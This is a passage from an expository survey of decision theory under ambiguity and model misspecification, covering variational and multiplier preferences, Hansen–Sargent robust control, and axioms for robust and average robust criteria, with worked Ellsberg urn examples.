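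The minimum is over all probabilities over states. The penalty c(p) lies between 0 and ∞ and is zero for at least one p, so the value of a constant act is its own utility. The penalty is also convex and lower semicontinuous, so it never jumps upwards at a limit. Preferences of this kind are called variational. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) applies the same axiom and formula to a statistician who compares loss functions and worries that her model is wrong.

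Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the formula as a game against an imagined opponent, Nature. The agent picks an act, and Nature then picks a probability p to make the act's expected utility low. Nature incurs a penalty c(p) for using p, so it picks a damaging probability only if the drop in expected utility outweighs the penalty.

Maxmin expected utility is the case where c is 0 on a closed convex set C and ∞ everywhere else. Priors in C then carry no penalty and priors outside it are ruled out, so V(f) is the lowest expected utility over C. The maxmin agent therefore counts each prior either fully or not at all. With a more general c, she can take every prior into account and give the far-fetched ones less influence.

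Lowering the penalty c makes an agent more ambiguity averse. If two agents share the same u and one has a lower c(p) for every p, the agent with the lower c values every uncertain act at most as highly as the other does, while they agree about constant acts. For maxmin agents, this is the earlier result that the more averse agent has the larger set of priors. When all odds are known, c has no effect, so variational agents maximise expected utility, as maxmin agents do.

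### Where the cost comes from

The proof follows the same route as the one for maxmin, and *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2023) presents both proofs. First, suppose the agent is indifferent between lotteries x and y, but ½x + ½z ≻ ½y + ½z for some lottery z. Weak certainty independence lets us replace z with x, which gives x ≻ ½x + ½y, and also with y, which gives ½x + ½y ≻ y. Then x ≻ y, which contradicts the indifference. So independence still holds among lotteries, and the agent has a utility function u over them.

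As before, let I(a) be the value of the utility profile a. The weaker axiom still implies the shift property I(a + k) = I(a) + k. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) also relies on this step. Suppose we mix an act with a sure utility of 0, mix a lottery with the same sure 0, and find the two mixtures equally good, where the act and the lottery each have weight α. Replacing the 0 with k in both mixtures adds (1−α)k to the utility of each in every state, and the axiom implies that they remain equally good. The scale property I(αa) = αI(a) no longer follows, because the axiom applies only when the mixture weights stay the same.

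Uncertainty aversion and the shift property together make I concave, as they did for maxmin. So for any profile b there is again a flat surface that touches I at b and lies on or above it everywhere else, and its coefficients form a probability P_b. The difference is in the surface's height. Under the scale property it had to pass through the origin. Now we have only

I(a) ≤ E_{P_b}[a] + k_b for every profile a, with equality at a = b,

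and k_b may be positive. It cannot be negative, because a profile of zeros is worth 0. For each probability p, define c(p) as the smallest number that keeps E_p[a] + c(p) at or above I(a) for every a:

c(p) = sup over a of { I(a) − E_p[a] }.

If no finite number is large enough, c(p) = ∞. The minimum of E_p[b] + c(p) over all p is then I(b), attained at p = P_b.

This formula defines the penalty in terms of choice: c(p) is the most by which the agent's value for an act can exceed the act's expected utility under p. If the penalty is high, she regards p as much too pessimistic about some act. Given u, c is the smallest penalty function that represents her preferences, and if u is unbounded, it is the only one. Doubling u doubles c.

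### Hansen and Sargent's criterion

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had proposed a rule of this type for macroeconomics in 2001, before anyone had axioms for it. Their agent has one reference probability q, which is her best guess but which she does not fully trust. The cost of an alternative p is its relative entropy from q, divided by λ:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + R(p‖q)/λ }.

These are multiplier preferences. λ measures how strongly the agent worries that q is misspecified, and many papers write θ for 1/λ. A higher λ lowers the penalty on distortions, so she guards against probabilities further from q. She never guards against a state that q gives zero probability, because any p that gives it positive probability has infinite relative entropy.

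The minimisation has an explicit solution. Let Z = E_q[exp(−λu(f))], and define a new probability by

p\*(s) = q(s) exp(−λu(f(s))) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging, u(f(s)) = −(1/λ) ln Z − (1/λ) ln(p\*(s)/q(s)). Substituting this for u in the expression to be minimised gives, for every p with finite relative entropy from q,

E_p[u(f)] + R(p‖q)/λ = −(1/λ) ln Z + R(p‖p\*)/λ.

Only the last term depends on p. It is never negative and is zero only when p = p\*. So p\* is the worst-case distribution, and the act's value is

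V(f) = −(1/λ) ln E_q[exp(−λu(f))].

*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) gives essentially this proof of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The worst-case q shifts probability towards the bad states. If one state yields 1 unit of utility less than another, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by e^λ.

For the bet on red, let q give red a probability of 0.5, the average of the two structured models, and let λ = 1. Then Z = 0.5e^(−1) + 0.5 ≈ 0.684, and the bet is worth −ln 0.684 ≈ 0.380. The worst-case probability of red is 0.184/0.684 ≈ 0.269, so the value is an expected utility of 0.269 plus a penalty of 0.111. By symmetry, a bet on black is also worth 0.380, with a worst-case probability of red of 0.731. A half-and-half mixture of the two bets is worth 0.5. Like Ellsberg's majority, the agent therefore prefers to place either bet on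 an urn that she knows to be half red, and she would give up as much as 0.12 in utility to do so.

| λ | Worst-case probability of red | Value of the red bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.137 |

As λ grows without limit, the value falls towards 0, the utility in the worst state that has positive probability under q. When λ is small, the value is close to expected utility minus λ/2 times the variance of utility, both calculated under q. This approximation gives 0.375 for the red bet at λ = 1. QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* shows that the approximation is exact if utility is normally distributed.

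This agent also shows the preference reversal that began the argument against certainty independence. She prefers a sure 0.4 to the red bet, which she values at 0.380. When each option is mixed with a sure 0, with weight 1/10 on the original option, she values the bet at −ln(0.5e^(−0.1) + 0.5) ≈ 0.049 and the sure option at 0.04, so she prefers the bet.

Hansen and Sargent also studied a related rule with a limit in place of a penalty. The agent values an act at its lowest expected utility over all p with R(p‖q) ≤ η. This is ordinary maxmin, with a ball around q as the set of priors. If η = 0.111, her worst prior for the red bet again gives red a probability of 0.269, but she values the bet at 0.269 because she adds no penalty. The two rules are easy to confuse because the worst-case distribution has the same exponential form in both, but QuantEcon points out that the λ needed to match a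 fixed η differs from act to act. Applied economists mostly use the penalty, which is easier to work with.

### What the sure-thing principle adds

Variational preferences form a broad class, so a theorem that covers all of them doesn't explain why anyone should choose relative entropy as the cost. Strzalecki found that multiplier agents differ from other variational agents in obeying Savage's sure-thing principle, applied to Anscombe–Aumann acts. If at least three disjoint events matter to the agent, she satisfies the variational axioms, the sure-thing principle and a technical continuity condition exactly when the multiplier formula represents her preferences for some u, q and λ. The continuity condition holds automatically if there are finitely many states. The reference probability q is unique, and λ is unique once we fix the scale of u; doubling u requires halving λ.

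That a multiplier agent obeys the principle follows from the closed form. Maximising V is the same as minimising

Σₛ q(s) exp(−λu(f(s))),

which has one term for each state. If two acts agree outside an event E, their terms outside E cancel, whatever the common outcome is.

The converse is more surprising. With three events that matter, the sure-thing principle and the other axioms imply that the agent ranks acts by

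Σₛ q(s) φ(u(f(s)))

for some increasing function φ. This form is called second-order expected utility, because the agent first takes the expected utility of the lottery in each state and then the expectation of a transformed version across states. Uncertainty aversion makes φ concave. The shift property says that adding k to the utility in every state leaves the ranking unchanged, so φ(x + k) has to represent the same preferences as φ(x). This requires numbers m(k) and n(k) such that

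φ(x + k) = m(k)φ(x) + n(k) for all x and k.

Where φ has a derivative, φ′(x + k) = m(k)φ′(x), so φ′ changes by the same factor over every interval of length k. This holds if φ′ is constant, in which case φ is linear and the agent maximises expected utility. It also holds if φ′ is exponential. Then φ(x) is −exp(−λx), up to scale and an additive constant, and applying the closed form in reverse gives the relative entropy cost.

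So relative entropy comes from combining two familiar axioms, neither of which involves entropy. The variational axiom gives the shift property, and Savage's axiom gives the sum over states. With any other penalty, except the extreme one that gives expected utility, preferences violate the sure-thing principle.

One example is the chi-square penalty, ½ Σₛ (p(s) − q(s))²/q(s). Hashidate's formula for penalties of this type implies that an agent with this penalty values an act at its expected utility minus half the variance of utility, as long as no state's utility exceeds the mean by 1 or more. Suppose three states are equally likely. Act f yields utility 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and g yields 0.38 in each.

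| Common utility in the third state | Value of f | Value of g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.222 | 0.237 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.544 |

The agent prefers g when the common utility is 0 and f when it is 1. Hashidate also compared relative entropy with a family of measures that includes chi-square. To a first approximation, all of them deduct a multiple of the variance. They differ once skewness matters, and only relative entropy yields the logarithm of an expected exponential.

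The axioms that characterise the ambiguity-averse multiplier rule include the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's three-colour bets were designed to break. Whether a multiplier agent can make the majority's choices between those bets depends on what we count as a state. If the states are the three colours, she can't, because the choices violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose instead that the states are two possible compositions of the urn, with the sixty unknown balls either all yellow or all black, and that q gives them equal probability. Each bet then yields a lottery with known odds in each state. Bets I and IV give winning chances of ⅓ and ⅔ respectively in both states. Bet II gives 0 or ⅔, which is worth 0.279 at λ = 1, and bet III gives 1 or ⅓, which is worth 0.612. She now prefers I to II and IV to III, as the majority do. The sure-thing principle still holds, but only for events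 about the composition, so it doesn't rule out these choices between bets on colours.

### What choices reveal about λ

Call an act purely subjective if it gives a definite prize in every state, with no lottery involved. On such acts, minimising the expected value of exp(−λu) under q is the same as maximising expected utility with the probability q and the utility function

v(z) = −exp(−λu(z)).

This v is a concave transformation of u, so it describes a more risk-averse agent than u does. Someone who sees only choices among purely subjective acts cannot tell whether the agent distrusts q or trusts it completely and dislikes risk more. Engineers had already used the same formula with known probabilities, where the exponential is an extra adjustment for risk. QuantEcon traces this use to the risk-sensitive control theory of Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981).

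For example, let z be an amount between 0 and 100 dollars. Ann has u(z) = √(z/100) and λ = 1. Bob maximises expected utility with v(z) = −exp(−√(z/100)). Both think red and black equally likely in the unknown urn. Ann values a 100-dollar bet on red at a utility of 0.380, the same as 14.4 dollars for certain. Bob is also indifferent between the bet and 14.4 dollars for certain, and he and Ann rank all purely subjective acts the same way.

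Ann and Bob value bets differently when the odds are known. Ann has no misspecification to fear in a bet on the half-red urn, so she values it at a utility of 0.5, or 25 dollars. Bob treats both urns alike and still values the bet at 14.4 dollars. So Ann makes Ellsberg's choices and Bob doesn't, even though each one's choices among bets on the unknown urn alone are consistent with expected utility.

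Strzalecki turned this into a way of measuring λ. The first step is to find the sure amount that the agent considers as good as the bet on the known urn, which gives the curvature of u. The second is to find the equivalent amount for the unknown urn and solve for the λ that explains the remaining gap. The second amount means little without the first, because an agent with linear utility u(z) = z/100 and λ ≈ 4.7 would also value the bet on the unknown urn at 14.4 dollars, but would value the bet on the known urn at 50. If u has more than one unknown parameter, the first step needs more than one bet.

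Macroeconomists often choose λ so that the available data could not easily distinguish the worst-case distribution from q. Strzalecki's method instead infers λ from choices, so it can be used to check whether the value used for a whole economy resembles that of any individual in it.

Strzalecki proved a second theorem that replaces the roulette wheel's known odds with a subjective source of uncertainty. The agent now faces two subjective sources, such as the weather and the urn, and has a probability for each. An independence condition for the first source replaces weak certainty independence, and the agent applies the entropy penalty only to the second. An observer therefore needs some source about which the agent is less worried. λ then measures the difference in her attitude to the two sources, and it would mean something else if she had doubts about the first source too.

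### Two doubts and one exponential

The multiplier agent has a single reference probability. If she has several structured models, she may doubt each of them and also doubt the weights π that she gives them. Let V_q(f) be the multiplier value of f around the model q, with strength λ. One way to include the second doubt is to combine these values with another exponential, of strength κ:

V(f) = −(1/κ) ln Σ_q π(q) exp(−κV_q(f)).

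As κ goes to zero, this becomes the plain average of the V_q, which is average robust control. Hansen and Sargent used the version with two strengths in 2007 and noticed that it simplifies when κ = λ. The closed form implies exp(−λV_q(f)) = E_q[exp(−λu(f))], so the outer exponential cancels the logarithm inside V_q and leaves the ordinary multiplier value around the average model. On the urn with λ = 1, the red bet is worth 0.210 around the model with 30% red and 0.584 around the one with 70%. Combining the two with κ = 1 gives 0.380, the same value that a single model with 50% red gave.

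Hashidate shows that no other outer function has this effect. Suppose λ stays fixed within each model and a continuous, strictly increasing function φ replaces the outer exponential. If the result equals the multiplier value around the average model for every act, every compact set of models and every belief over them, then φ must be −exp(−λx), up to scale and origin. Earlier derivations, including Strzalecki's, obtained the exponential from the shift property but left its strength free. Here its strength must equal the λ that the agent applies within each model.

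A natural thought is that an agent with κ ≠ λ might still look like a multiplier agent with some third strength λ′ between the two. For small stakes her behaviour towards any one act does fit such a value:

λ′ ≈ (1 − r)λ + rκ,

where r is the share of the variance of the act's utility that comes from the models' disagreement about its mean. But r varies from act to act. In Hashidate's example, an investor gives equal weight to two forecasts.

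| Forecast | Boom | Normal | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Let λ = 1 and κ = ⅓. The forecasts agree about a normal year, so a claim that pays 1 unit of utility in that state has r = 0, and her value for it requires λ′ = 1. They disagree about a boom, and a claim that pays in a boom has r ≈ 0.1 and requires λ′ ≈ 0.94. So no single strength and reference probability fit all her choices. Hashidate proved that the same is true whenever there are three or more states and exactly two distinct models. An observer who knows the models can work out λ and κ separately by seeing how she values acts with different r.

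Setting κ = λ makes the criterion much simpler, but it makes disagreement between the models irrelevant. Equally weighted models of 10% and 90% red give the red bet a value of 0.380, the same as equally weighted models of 30% and 70% or a single model of 50%. Hashidate sees no reason to assume that κ and λ are equal. If one of the investor's forecasts is her own and the other comes from an adviser, λ reflects her fear that either forecast is wrong about the market, while κ reflects her fear that she has misjudged how much to trust each.

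## How can an agent allow for all of its models being wrong?

An agent with two models of the urn, "30% red" and "70% red", can be unsure which fits better and can also doubt that either is right. If she averages them into a single reference probability for the multiplier rule, how much they disagree doesn't affect her choices. If she instead uses maxmin over the two models, more disagreement lowers the bet's value, but she acts as if one of them must be correct.

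*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* separates these doubts by distinguishing likelihoods from priors. A likelihood gives the probabilities of the data under each model, and a prior gives the weights on the models. An agent can doubt either or both. Averaging the likelihoods with the prior yields a single predictive distribution, and if we know only that she doubts this distribution, we can't tell whether she distrusts the likelihoods, the prior or both.

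In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) use axioms to derive a single criterion that represents each doubt separately.

### The distance to a set of models

The agent starts with a set Q of structured models, which she can defend on scientific or other substantive grounds. Every other probability is an *unstructured* model, which she has no particular reason to believe and uses only to check how badly an act could do if her structured models are wrong. Q is given as part of the problem, like the list of states, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives its set of priors from preferences.

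A statistical distance c(p, q) measures how far p is from the model q. It is never negative, is zero only when p = q, and need not be symmetric. The distance from p to the whole set Q is the distance to the nearest structured model. The robust criterion adds this distance as a penalty:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }.

The two minimisations can come in either order, so the agent can also find the penalised worst case around each model separately and then take the lowest:

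V(f) = min over q in Q of V_q(f), where V_q(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p, q) }.

If c(p, q) = R(p‖q)/λ, each V_q is a multiplier value, and

V(f) = min over q in Q of −(1/λ) ln E_q[exp(−λu(f))].

Hansen and Sargent had already proposed this entropic version. (In these papers λ multiplies the relative entropy, so it is the reciprocal of the λ used here.)

On the urn with λ = 1, the red bet is worth 0.210 around the 30% model and 0.584 around the 70% model, and the agent uses the lower value. Her worst-case probability of red is 0.136, well below either model's, and the penalty adds 0.074 to bring the value to 0.210. A bet on black is also worth 0.210, and a half-and-half mixture of the two bets is worth 0.5. She would give up as much as 0.29 in utility to place either bet on an urn she knows to be half red instead.

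| Structured models | Value of the red bet, models fully trusted | Value with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% red only | 0.5 | 0.380 |
| 30% and 70% red | 0.3 | 0.210 |
| 10% and 90% red | 0.1 | 0.065 |

Disagreement between models lowers the value from row to row, and fear of misspecification lowers it from the middle column to the last.

Adding the 50% model to the 30% and 70% models would change nothing, because the value around it lies between the values around the other two. With relative entropy, such "hybrid" models never matter for any act. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues defend this by arguing that a mixture of two models has less scientific motivation than either of them. With some other distances, a hybrid can be the worst model in the set.

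### A ranking she can justify and a choice she must make

The axioms use the same two preferences as the 2010 account of maxmin. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call ≽\*, the preference the agent can justify, her "mental" preference, and ≽^, the preference that governs her choices, her "behavioural" preference. The new step is that she allows for error in each model before she compares acts, so f ≽\* g exactly when V_q(f) ≥ V_q(g) for every q in Q.

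Suppose she can choose between the red bet and a sure utility of 0.2. The bet is worth at least 0.210 around either model, so she can justify taking it. If the sure utility is 0.25, the bet is worth less than that around the 30% model but more around the 70% model. She can justify neither choice, so she takes the sure option by default.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak certainty independence | The axiom from variational preferences holds for ≽\* |
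| Consistency | If f ≽\* g, then f ≽^ g |
| Caution | If x is constant and f ≽\* x fails, then x ≽^ f |
| Objective coherence | If f and g yield the same with probability one under every model in Q, then f ~\* g |
| Subjective coherence | p is in Q, or is a mixture of models in Q, exactly when the agent never values an act above its expected utility under p |
| Monotonicity in models | If f ≽\* g given Q, then f ≽\* g given any smaller set of models |
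| Separability | If f ≽\* g given each model in Q alone, then f ≽\* g given Q |

The mental preference must also rank all constant acts, favour mixtures in the usual way, and be complete when Q contains one model. The behavioural preference must satisfy independence for constant acts. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that, with these conditions and others on continuity and the range of utility, the axioms hold exactly when one utility function u and one distance c represent both preferences for every set Q. An agent who discards a model after new evidence therefore changes Q but keeps c. They also proved that c is unique given u.

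The objective coherence axiom requires c(p, q), like relative entropy, to be infinite whenever p gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under q. An agent who wants to guard against events that her models exclude therefore has to drop this axiom. The rest of the theorem still holds without it, but c(p, q) can then be finite when p gives such events positive probability.

### Which axiom carries the fear of misspecification?

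Fear of misspecification appears as a violation of independence in the mental preference ≽\*. If ≽\* satisfied full independence, each V_q(f) would be expected utility under q, and the robust criterion would reduce to maxmin over Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that even certainty independence rules out this fear. If either preference satisfies it, the agent chooses by maxmin over Q, and every p that is neither in Q nor a mixture of its members gets an infinite penalty. The theorem therefore assumes only weak certainty independence, which allows the fear.

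Certainty independence makes the value of a bet proportional to its prize, but an agent's fear of misspecification grows with the prize.

| Utility of the prize on red | Value with λ = 1 | Value as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.290 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.036 |

A maxmin agent with the same two models has a share of 0.3 in every row. The robust agent's share is close to that for small prizes, because almost all of the discount then comes from disagreement between the models. For large prizes, most of the discount comes from the agent's fear that both models are wrong.

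This fear can lead the agent to choose against all her models. The two models give the red bet expected utilities of 0.3 and 0.7, yet she takes a sure utility of 0.25 instead. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call an agent misspecification neutral if she always follows her models when they agree on which option has the higher expected utility, and they prove that within this framework only maxmin over Q has that property. With relative entropy, though, the robust agent still follows her models when two bets have the same prizes and differ only in the winning event. If event A is at least as likely as event B under every model, she is willing to bet on A rather than B.

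The two doubts also have separate axioms when theorists use only the behavioural preference, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues do in an appendix to derive the entropic criterion. Adding certainty independence gives maxmin over Q, adding an axiom of neutrality towards ambiguity gives the multiplier rule around one model, and adding both gives expected utility.

### Replacing the worst model with an average

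Under the robust criterion, an agent's fear of misspecification can vary, but caution makes her extremely averse to ambiguity between models. She judges each act by the worst model and then by the worst distortion of that model, so the common criticism that maxmin is too pessimistic applies even more strongly here.

Without caution, the mental preference keeps its form, and the final choice can combine the models in many ways:

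V(f) = J_Q(V_q(f), for q in Q).

The function J_Q must never fall when one of the V_q rises, and it must return v when every V_q equals v. The minimum is one such function. Another is the Bayesian version, which uses weights π on the models and an increasing function φ:

V(f) = φ⁻¹( Σ_q π(q) φ(V_q(f)) ).

If φ(x) = −exp(−κx), this is the criterion with strengths λ and κ that Hansen and Sargent used in 2007. Equivalently, the agent also considers other weights on the models, with a penalty equal to their relative entropy from π divided by κ. With λ = 1 and equal weights, raising κ moves the value of the red bet from a plain average towards the worst case.

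| κ | Value of the red bet |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 0.397 |
| 1 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 0.320 |
| 20 | 0.245 |
| No limit (robust criterion) | 0.210 |

The plain average is average robust control. If λ also goes to zero, the agent trusts each model fully and maximises subjective expected utility, which gives 0.5. The theorem without caution allows the average but does not justify choosing it over other rules. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues left the axioms for the Bayesian versions to later work, and Lanzani has since provided axioms for the plain average.

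The weights π need a new interpretation, because π(q) cannot be the probability that q is true if the agent thinks no model is true. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret it as her belief that q is the best fit, meaning the structured model closest to the true one. If the urn is really 40% red, the best fit under relative entropy is the 30% model, at a distance of 0.023 against 0.192 for the 70% model. Above 50% red, the 70% model fits better, so equal weights mean that she thinks the urn is equally likely to be mostly red or mostly black. This interpretation requires exactly one model to fit best, and which one does can depend on the distance she uses.

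### Estimating with a model that may be wrong

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* applies the robust criterion to a researcher who estimates an unknown θ from data. Each value of θ implies a distribution q_θ for the data, and these distributions are her structured models. She judges an estimator by its worst case, which is the largest value, over all θ and all data distributions p, of expected loss under p minus a penalty for the distance from p to q_θ. This makes sense only if θ has a meaning even when the model is wrong. The average effect of a treatment in a population has such a meaning, but a parameter of an assumed utility function may not.

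Further axioms on her preferences given θ determine the penalty. As with other variational preferences, certainty independence makes the penalty zero inside a set of allowed distributions and infinite outside it, while the sure-thing principle makes it proportional to relative entropy. An axiom adapted from Lanzani makes the strength of the entropy penalty the same for every θ.

The paper's new class, constrained multiplier preferences, combines a hard limit with an entropy penalty. Suppose two teams run an experiment and the researcher trusts only the first. She can require certain averages in the first team's data to match the model and penalise all other departures from it by relative entropy. The axiom behind this class, *indirect Pareto*, applies when she chooses between an uncertain loss and a constant one. She strictly prefers the uncertain loss exactly when she can split both losses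 into two parts that meet two conditions. Someone with only the hard limit must strictly prefer the first part of the uncertain loss to the first part of the constant, and someone with only the entropy penalty must strictly prefer the second part of the uncertain loss to the second part of the constant.

The paper also proves a large-sample bound on how well any sequence of estimators can do under this criterion, and constructs estimators that reach it. With squared-error loss and no hard limit, ordinary maximum likelihood is optimal. The entropy penalty amounts to exponentiating the loss, so the loss stays symmetric and still grows with the error, and maximum likelihood is optimal in large samples for losses of that kind. It remains optimal if the hard limit fixes only the means of the trusted averages. If the limit also fixes higher moments, such as their variances, the best estimator adds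 a linear correction based on those averages.

Many economists write down a full model but, fearing misspecification, estimate it from only a few of its implications. Under this criterion, that practice is suboptimal unless their fear is extreme. This conclusion depends on using relative entropy, which treats errors in every direction alike, except those the hard limit excludes. A researcher who fears a particular error more than others would need a different penalty.

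### Players who doubt a correct conjecture

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis by Riccardo Formenti, applies the version without caution to games. Large populations play a game repeatedly, and after each round a player sees some feedback about her opponents' actions. Her structured models are conjectures about how often the opposing population plays each action. In equilibrium, every action that players use must be optimal given some set of conjectures, and the feedback from that action must be consistent with every conjecture in the set.

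When players fear only ambiguity, every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming in this sense. Formenti shows that this is no longer true once they fear misspecification. In his example, player 1 chooses between H, which pays 1 if player 2 plays L and 0 otherwise, and T, which always pays ½. Player 2's best reply is L to H and R to T. In one Nash equilibrium, both populations split evenly between their two actions. Suppose players see everything their opponents do, so player 1 correctly believes that L has probability ½. Let the penalty for another probability p be (p − ½)². H is then worth ¼ and T is worth ½, so player 1 always plays T and the even split is not self-confirming. Both actions have the same expected payoff if player 1's conjecture is correct, but only H's expected payoff changes if it is wrong.

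More fear of misspecification can also destroy an equilibrium in which nobody mixes. Suppose all of population 1 play H, all of population 2 play L, and player 1's penalty is (p − 1)². H is worth ¾ to her, so she keeps playing it. If greater fear shrinks the penalty to 0.4 times its size, H is worth only 0.4 and she switches to T. When players face only ambiguity and can observe their payoffs, more aversion never removes an equilibrium, because they learn from feedback what their current action is worth and aversion lowers only the values of the alternatives. Fear of misspecification can lower the value of the current action too.

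This second equilibrium would survive under relative entropy, because Player 1 is certain of L and any distribution that gives R positive probability has an infinite penalty. Formenti proves that every Nash equilibrium without mixing survives under penalties of this type. He also proves that a self-confirming equilibrium exists whenever the distances are continuous or are multiples of relative entropy, and that more informative feedback can only shrink the set of equilibria.

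The results for ambiguity alone hold again if players observe their payoffs and put an infinite penalty on any distribution that would produce different feedback from their initial conjecture. Every distribution a player still considers then gives an action the same expected payoff as that conjecture, so fear of misspecification does not change the action's value.

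## What is average robust control, and which axioms characterise it?

An agent who doubts all of her models can still think that some fit better than others. Average robust control lets her act on both opinions. She works out the multiplier value of an act around each structured model q, as if q were her only model, and then averages these values with the weights π:

V(f) = Σ_q π(q) min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + R(p‖q)/λ }.

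Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, credits this rule to Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and their co-authors and supplies axioms for it. The closed form for multiplier preferences turns it into

V(f) = −Σ_q π(q) (1/λ) ln E_q[exp(−λu(f))].

For the bet on red with λ = 1, the expectation is 0.3e^(−1) + 0.7 ≈ 0.810 under the 30% model and 0.7e^(−1) + 0.3 ≈ 0.558 under the 70% model. Taking minus the logarithm of each gives the values in the last column.

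| Model | Worst-case probability of red | Penalty | Value of the red bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% red | 0.136 | 0.074 | 0.210 |
| 70% red | 0.462 | 0.122 | 0.584 |
| Average, with weights ½ and ½ | 0.299 | 0.098 | 0.397 |

A bet on black is also worth 0.397, and a half-and-half mixture of the two bets is worth 0.5.

*Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) uses an example with the same numbers, in which an agent chooses between the bet and a sure utility of 0.4. With equal weights on the two models, she narrowly prefers the sure 0.4. She switches to the bet once her weight on the 70% model exceeds about 0.507, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would switch at 0.25.

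In applications, a structured model is usually a theory simple enough to work with. In Lanzani's example, a central bank weighs a Keynesian model, in which monetary policy affects unemployment, against one in which inflation has no systematic effect on unemployment. The bank thinks neither is exactly right, and π is the probability it assigns to each being the best approximation. With only one model, it would follow the ordinary multiplier rule. Lanzani lets λ rise when the models explain past data badly, but the axioms below describe an agent at a single moment, with λ fixed.

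### Doubt within models but not between them

The multiplier rule around the average model, 50% red, gives the same bet a value of 0.380. To see where the extra 0.017 comes from, consider joint probabilities for the model and the colour. The agent's reference probability gives the pair (q, colour) the probability π(q) times the colour's probability under q. An alternative p can depart from this reference by changing the weights on the models, by changing the colour probabilities within each model, or both. Relative entropy splits accordingly:

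R(p‖reference) = R(m‖π) + Σ_q m(q) R(p_q‖q),

where m(q) is the weight that p gives to model q and p_q is its distribution of colours given q.

A multiplier agent guards against both kinds of change. Her worst case for the red bet raises the weight on the 30% model from 0.5 to 0.592 and lowers the probability of red within each model. An agent who follows average robust control guards only against changes within models, so m stays equal to π and the first term is zero. She is otherwise a multiplier agent. Because this extra constraint rules out some damaging probabilities, she never values an act below its multiplier value around the average model.

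Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, treat a misspecified predictive density and a misspecified prior as separate problems. Average robust control leaves out doubt about the prior, so an agent can be nearly certain that both of her models are wrong and still have complete confidence in the weights she gives them.

### States that name a model

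Choices between bets on colours do not show directly how an agent regards each model. Lanzani therefore uses a larger state space,

S = Ω × Δ(Ω),

where Ω is a finite set of outcomes and Δ(Ω) is the set of all probability distributions over them. A state (ω, ρ) names both the outcome ω and a distribution ρ. On the urn, four states matter: red with the 30% model, black with the 30% model, and the same two colours with the 70% model. An event is *structured* if it concerns only the model, as "the 30% model" does and "red" does not.

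In this space, each model gives positive probability only to its own states. Any distortion that moved probability from the 30% model's states to the 70% model's states would have infinite relative entropy. The value of an act therefore separates into one term for each model, and each term depends only on the act's payoffs under that model.

ρ should be read as the structured model that fits the urn best. Lanzani does illustrate structured events with bets on the urn's composition, but ρ cannot coherently be the true composition, because the agent fears that the true composition is neither 30% nor 70% red, while the axioms make every event that specifies another composition irrelevant to her choices. To settle a bet on which model fits best, someone would have to count the balls and apply a measure of fit.

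These bets are sometimes hard to imagine, because the correct model of an economy can't be checked directly, as the contents of an urn can. Lanzani points to work by Tommaso Denti and Luciano Pomatto that avoids them. Their condition requires a way to divide the states so that each model assigns probability one to its own part. With repeated draws from an urn, the long-run share of red would divide them this way, because each model implies a different share. Lanzani expects no conceptual difficulty in adapting the static axioms but leaves the extension to future work, because the account of how preferences change over time would become much more complicated.

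### The five axioms

The *Variational Axiom* collects the conditions for variational preferences: weak order, continuity, monotonicity, non-degeneracy, uncertainty aversion and weak certainty independence, together with a technical condition that makes the agent's probabilities countably additive. The urn bets illustrate uncertainty aversion, since the bets on red and black are worth 0.397 each but their mixture is worth 0.5. Like the multiplier agent, she prefers a sure 0.4 to the red bet but reverses that choice when both options are mixed with a large weight on a sure 0. Only the weak form of certainty independence allows this reversal.

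*Structured Savage* combines a finiteness condition with two of Savage's own postulates, applied to events about the model.

- Only finitely many states matter to the agent.
- Structured events obey the sure-thing principle. Suppose f pays like the red bet if the 30% model fits best, g pays a sure 0.2 in that case, and both pay h otherwise. She prefers f, because the red bet is worth 0.210 around the 30% model. She must still prefer f if we replace h with a sure 5 or a bet on black.
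- Her bets on models reveal which she thinks more likely, whatever the prize. If she would rather stake a 10-dollar prize on the 30% model than on the 70% model, she must make the same choice for 1,000 dollars.

The *Intramodel Sure-Thing Principle* applies to bets on outcomes once the agent takes a particular model as the best fit. Suppose she learns that the best model of Ellsberg's three-colour urn has 30 red, 40 black and 20 yellow balls. She then prefers a bet on black to a bet on red, and adding the same prize on yellow to both bets must not reverse her preference. Lanzani imposes the sure-thing principle on bets about models, and on bets about outcomes given a model, but not on bets about outcomes when the agent doesn't know the model. Ellsberg's three-colour bets are of that last kind, so the axioms allow her choices between them to violate the sure-thing principle.

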